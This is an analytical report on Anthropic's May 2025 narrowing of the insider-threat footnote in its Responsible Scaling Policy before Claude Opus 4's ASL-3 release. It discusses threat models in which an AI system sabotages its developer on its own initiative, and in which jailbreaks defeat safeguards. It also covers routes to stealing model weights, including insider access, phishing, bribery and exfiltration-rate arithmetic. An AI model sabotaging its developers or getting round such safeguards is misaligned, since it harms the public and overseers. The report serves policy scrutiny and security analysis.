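# Anthropic's May 2025 change to its insider security commitment before ASL-3

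## What did Anthropic promise about insiders, and what did it change?

In its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, publicly commits to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable of causing catastrophic harm. Anthropic first published the policy in September 2023 and has revised it several times since. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, changed one footnote, which concerns insiders (chiefly Anthropic's own employees) who might steal a model. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3, the standard the footnote belongs to. Critics objected that the company had loosened a commitment just before it first had to keep it.

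### Weights, thresholds and safeguards

A thief would be after the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers and, as Anthropic explained when it released Claude Opus 4, can do so without the protections that surround the model in normal use. Some of those protections are separate programs that monitor what users type and what the model answers, which a stolen copy does not include. Others are refusals that the model learned in training. In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2023) judged that further training could almost certainly remove these refusals for 1% of the original training cost or less. A company also cannot recall a stolen copy.

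The RSP requires stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic sets Capability Thresholds in advance, each defining a level of dangerous ability. The matching safeguards are grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASL), modelled loosely on US biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Each level has a Deployment Standard, which covers misuse by users, and a Security Standard, which covers theft of the model's weights. Until May 2025, every Anthropic model ran under ASL-2, whose security measures are meant to stop only most opportunistic attackers.

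Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) requires the ASL-3 Security Standard for models that reach either of two thresholds. A model reaches CBRN-3 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It reaches AI R&D-4 if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. CBRN-3 also requires the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, while AI R&D-4 instead requires a written case that Anthropic has identified and contained the risks from a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic expected to need ASL-4 or higher for two further thresholds, CBRN-4, which concerns help to state weapons programmes, and AI R&D-5, which concerns a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. ASL-3 security therefore has to be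 sufficient for any model that has reached at least one of the lower thresholds but neither of the higher ones.

Anthropic fully assesses a model when it is notably more capable than the last one it fully assessed. The policy defines "notably more capable" as a fourfold rise in "effective compute" (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements made after training. If the company cannot show that the model is sufficiently far below a threshold, it must act as though the model had crossed it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, then decide whether the ASL-3 safeguards are in place. They share that decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

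Under its written policy, if Anthropic falls short of the standard, it may use interim measures that give the same level of assurance. If it cannot put such measures in place for security, it must delete the weights, and it must not train models of equal or greater capability until it meets the standard. Whether the company may keep a model can therefore depend on how the standard defines an attacker.

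### What the ASL-3 Security Standard covers

The standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It covers hacktivists, terrorist organisations, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime, corporate spies, "internal employees", and state programmes that use known techniques against many targets. It excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, "through novel attack chains or insider compromise", and about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state and the skill to exploit previously unknown flaws. Anthropic says it excludes these attackers because further testing should confirm that the model would add little to the harm they can already do.

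To show that it meets the standard, Anthropic has to identify the threats to its model weights, put controls in place against them, plan audits that include independent testing by expert attackers, and document how the same criteria are met when a model runs on a partner's systems. The controls range from encryption and physical security to traps for intruders. Anthropic expected the work to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees. The policy seldom prescribes a particular device, so what it requires depends largely on its list of the attackers that the controls have to stop.

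Both lists are unchanged in version 2.2. The main text still puts "internal employees" in scope, and the summary at the front still describes ASL-3 security as protection against non-state attackers, which would include an employee who steals for money or out of a grudge. The limits on the promise about employees are in a footnote to the words "internal employees."

### From version 1.0 to version 2.2

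Version 1.0 of the policy, from September 2023, had no such footnote. Its ASL-3 goal was that non-state attackers should be unlikely to succeed in stealing the weights, and that states should be unable to steal them without significant expense. It excluded the same small number of state-backed non-state groups, but it did not exclude any class of insider. Anthropic's insider threat programme was to require multi-party controls, so that no one person could act alone, and to encourage staff to report risks. Staff were to use the weights through managed interfaces, without downloading them, and to know that Anthropic monitored what they did there. A dedicated team of in-house attackers was to help test for insider threats. Version 1.0 did not specify how well these controls had to work against an insider, so it is hard to say exactly how much protection it promised.

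Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective on 15 October 2024, replaced most of the specific measures with outcomes and introduced the two lists. In the discussion under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post from that month, one participant found the new security standard vaguer than the old one, and another replied that it was much more specific about whom Anthropic had to defend against. The insider footnote first appeared in version 2.0. Version 2.1, effective on 31 March 2025, added a threshold and split another, but kept the footnote word for word. The table compares its wording with that of footnote 11 in version 2.2.

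| | Versions 2.0 and 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic will do | "robust insider risk controls to mitigate most insider risk" | "robust controls to mitigate basic insider risk" |
| Whom it leaves out | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Who poses basic insider risk | No definition | Someone who "does not have persistent or time-limited access" to the relevant systems |
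| Who poses sophisticated insider risk | No definition | Someone who "has persistent access or can request time-limited access" to them |
| When protection will improve | During "our ASL-4 preparations" | During "ongoing preparations for higher security levels" |

The relevant systems are those "that process model weights", a phrase that the policy does not explain.

The old footnote excluded insiders only if they were highly sophisticated and a government was behind the theft. The new footnote excludes insiders who meet either condition, and it drops the word "highly". Version 2.2 also defines "sophisticated" by access alone, whereas in security the word usually refers to skill, planning and resources. Under the new definition, an engineer with standing access to the weights is a sophisticated insider even if careless, and a brilliant hacker who has no access and no way to request it is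 a basic one.

Alongside version 2.0, Anthropic published a non-binding description of the controls it intended for ASL-3. It planned to replace persistent, high-privilege access to the weights with temporary access limited to the permissions needed for the job. An employee would have to give a justification, get a colleague's approval and confirm the request on a hardware device. If a company works this way, employees normally get access to the weights by requesting it for a limited time. The new definition of a sophisticated insider includes everyone who can make such a request, along with the few who don't need to.

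### Four people under two footnotes

Suppose four people at Anthropic might each try to steal the weights. The first is an office employee who has no access to systems that process the weights and no way to request it. The second is a researcher who could request time-limited access but has never done so. The third is an engineer with standing access who acts alone, for money. The fourth is an engineer with the same access whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited.

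| Person | Old footnote | New footnote |
|---|---|---|
| Office employee without access | In scope | In scope, as a basic insider |
| Researcher who could request access | In scope | Fits both definitions |
| Engineer with standing access | In scope | Out of scope, as a sophisticated insider |
| Engineer working for a foreign state | Out of scope if "highly sophisticated" | Out of scope, as both a sophisticated and a state-compromised insider |

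The entries for the old footnote are open to one objection: Anthropic had promised to mitigate "most" insider risk, and it could have argued that an engineer with standing access was part of the rest. But it named only one kind of insider as out of scope, and an engineer who steals for money is not that kind. The natural reading is that the standard covered this engineer until 14 May 2025.

The amendment changed less for the fourth person than it appears to. The main text already excluded state programmes that target Anthropic through "insider compromise", so a recruited engineer was probably outside the standard before the footnote changed. Here the amendment mostly made the footnote consistent with the list above it. The exclusion based on access was new, because it removed people without government backing.

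Both sentences of the footnote apply to the researcher, but they conflict on whether Anthropic's commitment covers this person. The researcher does not currently have access of either kind, which meets the definition of basic insider risk, and Anthropic promises to mitigate that. But the researcher can also request time-limited access, which is enough to count as sophisticated insider risk, and that is out of scope.

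The two categories overlap, but they also leave a gap. A contractor who is given a week's access by a manager and cannot request more fits neither category. The contractor is not a basic insider because the access is time-limited, and is not a sophisticated insider because they neither have persistent access nor can request it.

The most likely explanation is loose drafting. Anthropic probably meant to separate people with a route to the weights from people without one, in which case the researcher and the contractor are both out of scope. A narrower reading would keep the researcher in scope until a request succeeds. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive decides how to interpret unintentionally ambiguous text, and Anthropic aims to clarify it in the next update. That update, version 3.0, took effect more than nine months later, on 24 February 2026. Until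 then, the people responsible for meeting the standard could also decide how it applied to anyone in the researcher's position.

### The release of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 standards when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had decided after launching its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, that its next most advanced model would get the stronger protections whether or not tests had shown a need for them. The tests then gave some cause for concern. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some tasks that stand in for weapons work, including tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers reported that it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tried before. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the CBRN-3 threshold but could not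 rule it out, and it described the activation as a precaution that it might later reverse.

That position confused at least one commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, who asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic merely treats as if it had. The policy requires the same safeguards in both cases. If Anthropic cannot show that a model is safely below the threshold, it must apply the higher standard. The safeguards are called "precautionary" because Anthropic is uncertain about the model, but they are still mandatory.

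In the release announcement, Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls. Two people had to authorise access to the model weights, and limits on the flow of data out of secure systems were meant to make it hard to copy something as large as a model unnoticed. Both measures can hinder insiders as well as outsiders. Anthropic also said it would keep improving "mitigations against more sophisticated insider threats", which is consistent with the new footnote. It was still trying to stop such insiders, but the standard no longer required it to be highly protected against them.

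The next day, 23 May, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* that Anthropic had "quietly weakened their ASL-3 security requirements" a week before announcing the protections. But Anthropic had recorded the amendment in the policy's changelog, with a justification from its threat models, and had posted a marked-up copy on its policy page, where it called version 2.2 a "minor revision". The amendment changed only a few sentences in a document of about twenty pages, but its effect on security depends on how many people have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. The policy does not give either number.

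## Do Anthropic's reasons for the change hold up?

The changelog at the end of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) justifies the amendment in two sentences, which deal separately with CBRN-3 and AI R&D-4. Both rely on threat models, meaning accounts of who could do harm with a model and how. For CBRN-3, the argument runs:

1. The danger is that large numbers of people gain access to an unguarded model.
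2. A universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, is more likely than theft to give them that access.
3. Only a relatively small number of employees could steal the weights.
4. So these employees do not significantly affect the level of risk, and the ASL-3 Security Standard need not cover them.

For AI R&D-4, it is shorter:

1. The danger is that an AI system working inside the company sabotages it on its own initiative.
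2. Such sabotage generally does not depend on anyone stealing the weights.
3. So, again, the standard need not cover insiders who could steal them.

Anthropic defended the change on grounds of risk alone. It did not argue that stopping these insiders would be too burdensome, although that would have been an understandable reason. When a commenter asked Ryan Greenblatt why the company would resist stronger security, he replied that it can make research less efficient. For example, a second, randomly chosen person might have to inspect all the code and commands whenever a researcher works directly with the weights.

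### Many users, one thief

The comparison between jailbreaks and theft is plausible. Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a publicly available model and can share any universal jailbreak they find. Stealing the weights takes either access or considerable skill, and the thief then needs hardware to run the model. Anthropic's protections reflect the same priorities. Of the seven it lists against basic chemical and biological misuse in a 2026 risk report, six deal mainly with misuse of the model as Anthropic offers it, and one with the security of the weights.

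But theft can still matter even if it is the less likely route. In its May 2025 account of the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic reported that experts need significant effort to find universal jailbreaks, that some jailbreaks make the model much less capable, and that it aims to strengthen its filters against new ones within days to weeks. None of these obstacles applies to someone with a stolen copy. Anthropic also noted that weapons work mostly requires repeated help over a long period, and that stolen weights would give a thief such lasting access. As defences against jailbreaks improve, theft accounts for a larger share of the remaining risk.

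The premise about the number of employees is weaker. It concerns how many people could steal the model, but the danger at CBRN-3 depends on how many end up using it, and one thief who puts the weights online can supply them all. Greenblatt made a similar objection, arguing that as models become more valuable, people will have other motives to steal them, and that a stolen copy could spread widely while users learn to get more out of it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, noted in its report on securing model weights that at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had already leaked irretrievably. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral. Still, a company that bought stolen weights would have good reason to keep them to itself, so they would spread only if the buyer was careless or the thief wanted them public.

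Later events revealed another way for many people to reach a less guarded model, besides the changelog's two routes of jailbreaks and theft. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, from May 2025 until April 2026 these did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access. They needed neither a jailbreak nor stolen weights to avoid the classifiers. The lapse doesn't affect Anthropic's ranking of jailbreaks above theft, and it fits the broader claim that mass access is likely to come from something other than theft.

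Greenblatt himself partly accepted the CBRN argument. He was "somewhat sympathetic" to the idea that security matters little at this threshold, and he later wrote that there was a defensible case for the new requirement there. He also thought the immediate danger was limited. He guessed that the models of May 2025, with no safeguards at all, would cause about 50,000 expected deaths a year (a probability-weighted average), and he did not think a temporary drop in security for Claude Opus 4 was a big deal. He added that other companies' security commitments were worse. He considered OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro about as likely as Opus 4 to cross the ASL-3 threshold, with much weaker protections.

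### Does the reason for excluding states apply to employees?

Anthropic gives a different reason for leaving out state programmes that target it. It says the model should add little to the harm they can already do. A state that runs a weapons programme already employs specialists, so it gains little from a model that helps beginners.

That reason covers an engineer recruited by such a state, because the weights end up with the state, but not an engineer who acts alone. To assess CBRN-3, Anthropic compares what people could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumes that they have money and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. A software engineer who has never worked in a biology laboratory fits that description well, and so might the people who buy a copy from the engineer.

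In Anthropic's favor, staff may have internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public products, so an engineer who wanted help with a weapon might not need to steal a model. But unlike misuse at work, theft would let the engineer use the model outside the company's monitoring and give it to others. The exclusion of lone insiders therefore has to rest on the changelog's claim that there are few of them.

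The reason given for states also applies mainly to weapons. A government with excellent biologists could still gain a great deal from a model that does the work of an AI researcher.

### Criminals who use an employee's account

The standard still requires protection against organised cybercrime groups, which often break in by taking over an employee's account or device. Greenblatt doubted that Anthropic could be "highly protected" against these groups without also protecting the weights from the excluded employees, assuming that the exclusion covers a large share of technical staff. The attack routes Anthropic considered for ASL-3 include malware and phishing aimed at employees' devices, coercion of employees, and attackers extending limited initial access. RAND cites the breach at LastPass, a password-management company, which began on an employee's personal computer through a flaw in media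 software for which a patch had existed for more than two years.

Anthropic can stop some of these intruders without stopping the employee. Its two-party control requires a physical security key as well as a colleague's approval. A criminal who has stolen a password still lacks the key, but the employee has it and can give a colleague a believable reason for the request. This difference largely disappears once an intruder controls a device on which the employee already has access. Anthropic then needs measures that would also restrict the employee, such as limits on how fast data can leave the system.

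Bribery is harder to classify. If a criminal gang pays an engineer who has standing access, the gang is in scope but the engineer is not, and the policy has no rule for that case.

Greenblatt also objected that the exclusion gives employees less basis for complaining that the company falls short of its security standard. Employees who know about security can judge it by asking how easily they could steal the weights themselves, but their answer is weaker evidence of a shortfall if the standard does not aim to stop them.

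### RAND's Security Level 3

RAND sorts security into five levels according to the attackers a system can probably stop. It defines Security Level 3 (SL3) as "a system that can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats". These attackers are world-renowned criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees and industrial spies. Anthropic lists similar groups as in scope for ASL-3, but now leaves out disgruntled employees with access to the relevant systems. Security Level 2 does not cover insiders, and RAND warns that they are one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

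RAND's suggested measures for SL3 are much more specific than Anthropic's policy:

- Nobody has persistent access to the weights, and authorised staff normally work through software that makes copying difficult.
- At most 100 people can run their own code on the weights, with a limit on how much data they can take out. At most 50 can work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 can make copies.
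- At least two people approve any change to sensitive code.
- Staff with access to the weights go through extensive screening every six months, and outside experts hired to attack the system also test what an insider could do.

RAND puts insiders and criminal groups at the same level because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures overlap only partly. It adds that reducing insider risk also reduces the risk from outsiders who pose as insiders or get into their devices. This supports Greenblatt's doubt about organised crime, because a company that takes insiders out of its standard may also lose some of its protection against hackers.

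The comparison has limits, partly because Anthropic never promised to meet SL3. Its policy lists RAND's report among the guidance it will follow "where appropriate". RAND interviewed 32 experts, who generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk but disagreed about the details of SL3. Some insisted that the number of people with access had to be cut to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. RAND also does not specify which level a given model needs. Its report is good evidence of what protection against organised crime usually involves, but it doesn't show whether a CBRN-3 model is dangerous enough to need protection from staff.

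### Theft and AI research

The argument about AI R&D-4 conflicts with the rest of the policy, which requires models at this threshold to meet the ASL-3 Security Standard. That standard is meant to prevent theft, while the written case about a model pursuing its own goals deals with sabotage. There would be little reason to require the standard if theft hardly mattered at AI R&D-4.

When Anthropic introduced the threshold in October 2024, it also gave a broader reason for watching models' ability to do AI research. It warned that this ability could lead to rapid, unpredictable advances in AI, which might outpace its own capacity to evaluate and address new risks. A company running a stolen model could bring about such advances too.

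This was Greenblatt's main objection. A model that can replace an entry-level researcher is also fast, cheap and better than any human at some narrow tasks. A less careful or openly hostile developer could use a stolen copy to speed up its own work. He guessed that a model just over the threshold would make AI research about 1.5 times as fast, and estimated that the *AI 2027* forecasters would put the figure nearer two. A thief would also save the cost of training, which RAND reports as $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

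Protecting the weights would not remove this danger. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a follow-up to the earlier report, points out that some of the know-how behind AI systems can be passed to a rival in a brief conversation. An insider could therefore help a competitor without copying a model. But a competitor with only the know-how would still have to train a model, whereas stolen weights are ready to use.

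Anthropic's focus on sabotage also left a gap between its protections. Its 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 considered harm caused largely by the model's own actions and set aside threats that involve intentional harm by people. That limit is reasonable for a report on sabotage, but neither that report nor the ASL-3 Security Standard covers an engineer who sells the weights to a reckless competitor. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found a related omission in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it.

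### How far ASL-3 has to stretch

Greenblatt's objection becomes stronger as models improve, because ASL-3 security has to suffice until a model reaches the next threshold, CBRN-4. A model at that threshold can substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state that already has expert teams. For now, Anthropic defines this as raising a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. A model just short of that could be very useful to a small group of trained people. The changelog's emphasis on large numbers of users therefore suits a model that has just reached CBRN-3 better than one close to CBRN-4.

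AI R&D-5 concerns the overall pace of AI progress, which Anthropic measures by the effective compute behind the world's most capable model. It estimated that, from 2018 to 2024, the computing power used in training grew 4.2-fold a year. Better algorithms multiplied effective compute by a further 2.8 each year, and improvements made after training multiplied it by about 3. Together, these come to about 35-fold growth a year. The threshold is two years of this progress in one year, or 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounds to 1,000-fold.

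Research can improve software faster than anyone can build data centres, so most of the extra growth would probably have to come from software. If computing power kept growing 4.2-fold a year, software would have to supply the remaining 240-fold or so, compared with 8.4-fold before. Because these gains multiply, that is about two and a half times the old rate of progress. Greenblatt guessed that AI research might be running about five times as fast before Anthropic had to move to ASL-4 security. He suggested that the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, should trigger ASL-4 instead.

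He also worried that measurements would lag behind the models, and Anthropic has since reported such difficulties. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, but said the threshold was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Six months later, the company was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than in its earlier assessments, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company's most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability.

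Anthropic could reply in two ways. The first is that it had committed to adding thresholds wherever ASL-3 would be insufficient, so it could have set an intermediate one, although it had not done so when Greenblatt wrote. The second is that other companies will release equally powerful models or lose them to theft anyway. Greenblatt answered that the policy was supposed to describe safeguards that would keep risk acceptable if every developer adopted them. The policy does allow Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards, but Anthropic must then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Anthropic did not invoke that clause in the changelog.

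Anthropic later drew a similar distinction between weapons and AI research. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) recommends that developers of models that help with basic chemical and biological weapons take precautions against "opportunistic theft". For models that could compress two years of AI progress into one, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access would gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic does not commit to following these industry recommendations on its own. The recommendation about insiders starts at roughly the level of AI R&D-5.

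The argument about CBRN-3 is the stronger of the two. Its central claim, that a jailbreak is the more likely way for many people to get an unguarded model, is credible, and the change's most detailed critic partly accepted the conclusion. It was also the argument that mattered for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic placed under ASL-3 because of CBRN-3. The argument about AI R&D-4 shows only that one danger does not require theft. It omits the danger that someone else runs the model, which does require theft. Anthropic could have excluded these insiders for CBRN-3 alone, but it changed the standard for both thresholds, so it needed both arguments to hold up.

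## Was Anthropic failing its own standard before the change?

Reasons based on threat models do not explain why Anthropic narrowed its standard that week. Greenblatt found the timing "quite suggestive" of a breach. He starts from the rule that Anthropic must have ASL-3 security in place once it decides it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, even before release. Anthropic must have reached that decision about Claude Opus 4 before releasing it on 22 May 2025, and probably before 14 May. If its security had already met the old standard, Anthropic would have had little need to lower that standard. So the measures it had ready may have met only the new standard, and Anthropic may have been in breach between the decision and the amendment.

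The version history adds some support. Anthropic had revised the policy six weeks earlier, on 31 March, without changing the insider footnote, though it could have made the same arguments about jailbreaks and sabotage then. Something probably made the company look at the footnote again in those six weeks, most likely its preparation for Claude Opus 4.

But a link between the amendment and the release does not show that Anthropic had already broken the rule. It may have changed the rule to avoid breaking it on 22 May. Greenblatt objected to that as well, writing that lowering the bar at the last minute "isn't how safety policies are supposed to work". Such a change would be a reason to trust the policy less, but not a violation of it.

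### Ways Anthropic could have complied

Greenblatt himself listed several innocent explanations. One is that Anthropic used temporary measures that met the old standard but were too burdensome to keep. Anthropic's policy allows interim measures, and the company gives the example of storing the weights on an isolated network used for nothing else. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve such measures, and must share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Greenblatt added that Anthropic could have deleted any copies of the weights outside secure storage until the amendment took effect.

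This explanation fits the dates well. A company can restrict access to an unreleased model fairly easily, because few people need it. Once the model is on sale, its weights have to run on many machines, which engineers have to keep working. The old standard would therefore have become much harder to meet on the day of release. If this is what happened, Anthropic complied throughout, but it lowered the standard because the old one was inconvenient, which is not the reason it gave.

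A late security assessment may also have found a weakness, with Anthropic relying on temporary measures until it changed the policy. In its May 2025 account of the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic reported that outside auditors had reviewed its initial design for the controls and suggested important improvements. It did not say when these audits took place or whether they dealt with insiders. Greenblatt thought it would be bad if compliance depended on a last-minute assessment.

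The decision about Claude Opus 4's capabilities could also have come after 14 May. That would have left Anthropic only eight days to decide that it could not rule out the threshold, confirm that the model did not need ASL-4, write a report arguing that its safeguards were sufficient, and share the decision with the board and the Trust. Some of these steps can happen in parallel, but Greenblatt hoped the decision had not come so late. He said it would be especially bad if Anthropic had delayed its tests until the lower standard was in force.

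Anthropic had chosen the stronger protections in advance, which makes a late decision slightly more plausible. Staff who expected to apply ASL-3 anyway had less reason to hurry the formal finding. The policy limits this delay only loosely, since testing and the decision should "ideally" finish within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable.

The duty could also have begun earlier than Greenblatt's main argument assumes. He doubted that Anthropic could rule out CBRN-3 for Claude Sonnet 4, which was released the same day as Opus 4, or for other models less capable than Opus 4. If he was right, ASL-3 security was already overdue for those models. Anthropic disagreed, reporting that Sonnet 4 had improved only modestly and had not come close to the thresholds of concern.

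Greenblatt did not list one other innocent explanation. Claude Opus 4 was the first model for which Anthropic had to argue in writing that it met the ASL-3 Security Standard. The people writing that argument had to show that the company would "mitigate most insider risk", and they may have asked for a definition simply because the policy did not define that phrase. Anthropic wrote in the changelog that the old footnote "explicitly" excluded only state-compromised insiders, which leaves room for the view that it had implicitly excluded others. But Anthropic had called earlier changes to its list of attackers a clarification, and it did not describe this change that way. It argued that protection against the newly excluded insiders was not warranted, which makes more sense if the old standard had covered them.

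### The controls in place in May 2025

The excluded employees still need a second person to approve their access to the weights, so a malicious engineer would have to deceive or recruit a colleague. The permission also expires automatically. The protection is weaker if someone can reach the weights without making a request, for example by administering the machines that run the model. It is unclear from Anthropic's description whether anyone can.

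Limits on outgoing data make theft slower. If a model's weights fill one terabyte, a thief could copy them in a little over two hours over a connection that carries one gigabit per second. Capping outgoing traffic at ten megabits per second would stretch that to more than nine days, giving the security team far more time to notice. The cap works against employees as well as hackers because it doesn't depend on who is sending the data. In May 2025, Anthropic called its own limits "preliminary" and expected them to become strict enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult, so they were presumably not that strict yet.

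The table lists the items most relevant to insiders from Anthropic's non-binding October 2024 plan and compares them with what the company reported when it released Claude Opus 4.

| Control | Plan, October 2024 | Report, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Temporary access, with a hardware key, a justification and a colleague's approval | In place |
| Limits on outgoing data | Not listed | In place, but preliminary |
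| Software on staff devices | Only approved programs can run | In place |
| Decoys | Traps for intruders, including fake model weights | Traps in place; fake weights not mentioned |
| Research tools | Tools that give no direct access to the weights | Not described |
| Insider threat programme | A structured programme that encourages staff to report risks | Not described |
| Simulated attacks | Tests by outside experts, including insider scenarios | Tests in place; insider scenarios not mentioned |

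Anthropic carried out much of the plan and added the data limits, which it considered more experimental than its other measures. The gaps in its public description are weak evidence of failure, because the company described only some of its more than 100 new controls and its ASL-2 standard already called for an insider risk programme that ties access to people's jobs. Still, several of the items it didn't describe are among those that would help most in judging whether it had met its old promise about insiders.

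The other figures in the report do not settle the matter either. Anthropic had 5.2% of its employees in security and related roles, just inside the 5–10% it had expected to need. That figure reflects effort, and even a well-staffed team can leave a way for an insider to steal a model. The outside audits that Anthropic singled out examined the design of its controls. Such an audit can show that a rule requiring two approvals is sensible, but not that staff always follow it. Anthropic also held general security certifications such as ISO 27001, which cover how a company manages information security but do not test whether an engineer could steal a model.

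These controls might reasonably have met the old standard, since Anthropic had promised only to mitigate "most" insider risk and the controls combined second-person approval, expiring access, monitoring and data limits. But the company was still "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to them. Exceptions matter most for insider risk because insiders are the people likely to know about them. Anthropic did not publish how many exceptions there were, how many people had access, or the results of any test in which someone tried to steal the weights as an insider.

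Anthropic was also more direct about its safeguards against misuse than about its security. It said it believed the safeguards met the ASL-3 Deployment Standard and referred readers to a separate report for the full argument. For security, it matched its measures to each part of the standard but did not similarly say that it was "highly protected". Secrecy may explain some of the difference, since a detailed argument about security could help an attacker. By releasing the model under ASL-3, Anthropic also implied that its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer had found the security sufficient, but the version of the policy then in force did not require them to consider whether that security would stop the excluded insiders.

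The evidence fits a change made to avoid a future breach of the standard at least as well as it fits a breach that had already happened. Anthropic had strong controls, some of them unfinished, and was about to move a model from limited internal use to wide commercial use. After the release, it would probably have struggled to show that it met the old standard. This inference rests on the timing and the unfinished controls, and it is little evidence of a breach before 14 May, when isolation could have made up for those controls.

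### Did Anthropic follow its rules for changing the policy?

Under the policy's amendment rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board of directors approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version before it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog.

The public record shows that Anthropic met part of this rule. It published version 2.2, added an entry to the changelog and gave its reasons. The entry does not mention the board's vote or the Trust's opinion, so outsiders cannot check whether those steps were taken. The policy page gives 14 May as both the date of the update and the date it took effect. If Anthropic posted the text that day before the change took effect, it complied on timing, because the rule sets no minimum notice period.

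On paper, lowering the standard required more approval than adopting temporary measures. Two executives can approve temporary measures and then inform the board, whereas an amendment needs the board's consent. But the policy does not stop Anthropic from amending a standard just before it first applies, or even after a model has triggered it. The two executives who propose amendments also decide whether the company's safeguards are good enough. If the safeguards fall short, the executives can improve them or ask the board to change the standard.

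Anthropic defended this process when a journalist questioned it. On the day of the release, Garrison Lovely reported in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company had dropped a separate 2023 promise to define ASL-4, and the tests that would warn of it, before training an ASL-3 model. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. A spokesperson answered the broader complaint that Anthropic could walk back its commitments by saying that it had "a defined process in place" and was rigorous in using it. That fairly answers the charge that Anthropic can change the policy on a whim, but the process does not prevent a badly timed change.

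Anthropic did not hide the change, though Greenblatt called it "quiet". Greenblatt himself praised the company for keeping a policy page that makes changes easy to see. Anthropic's report on the ASL-3 protections also listed sophisticated insiders as out of scope and referred readers to version 2.2 for the definition.

Yet a reader could easily have missed how much had changed. Anthropic announced on the policy page and in the changelog that the standard now excluded "sophisticated insiders", but did not explain there that the term depended on access, not skill. That explanation appeared only in the footnote and the marked-up copy, and one person replying to Greenblatt could not find the marked-up copy at first. The report on the protections, published eight days after the amendment, did not mention that the exclusion was new. "Quietly" fairly describes how Anthropic presented the change,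 as long as it does not imply secrecy.

Some readers judged the change more harshly. One commenter had long assumed that AI companies would revise these policies whenever they got in the way of a release, and took the amendment as confirmation, although the public record of changes was slight evidence against that view. Greenblatt, by contrast, believed that Anthropic's staff took the policy seriously, and he did not expect them to violate its procedures in deliberate, clear-cut ways. If Anthropic's leaders could not meet a requirement, he expected them to do what they thought best, perhaps by editing the policy in a defensible way. An amendment made in time to avoid a breach would fit that prediction.

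### Who could find out?

Greenblatt complained in part that outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had been meeting its own standard before the change. He asked what had triggered the change, how many employees it affected and why Anthropic believed it had remained in compliance. He thought an unreported breach would be worrying even if the stakes were low, because the same system of self-policing would apply to far more capable models.

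Anthropic has reported breaches of its policy before. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had left basic techniques out of some tests, among other lapses, all of which it judged to pose minimal risk. In the same update, it loosened the requirement it had missed by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The entry for version 2.2 contains no such disclosure. There may have been no breach, or Anthropic may not have seen the matter as one.

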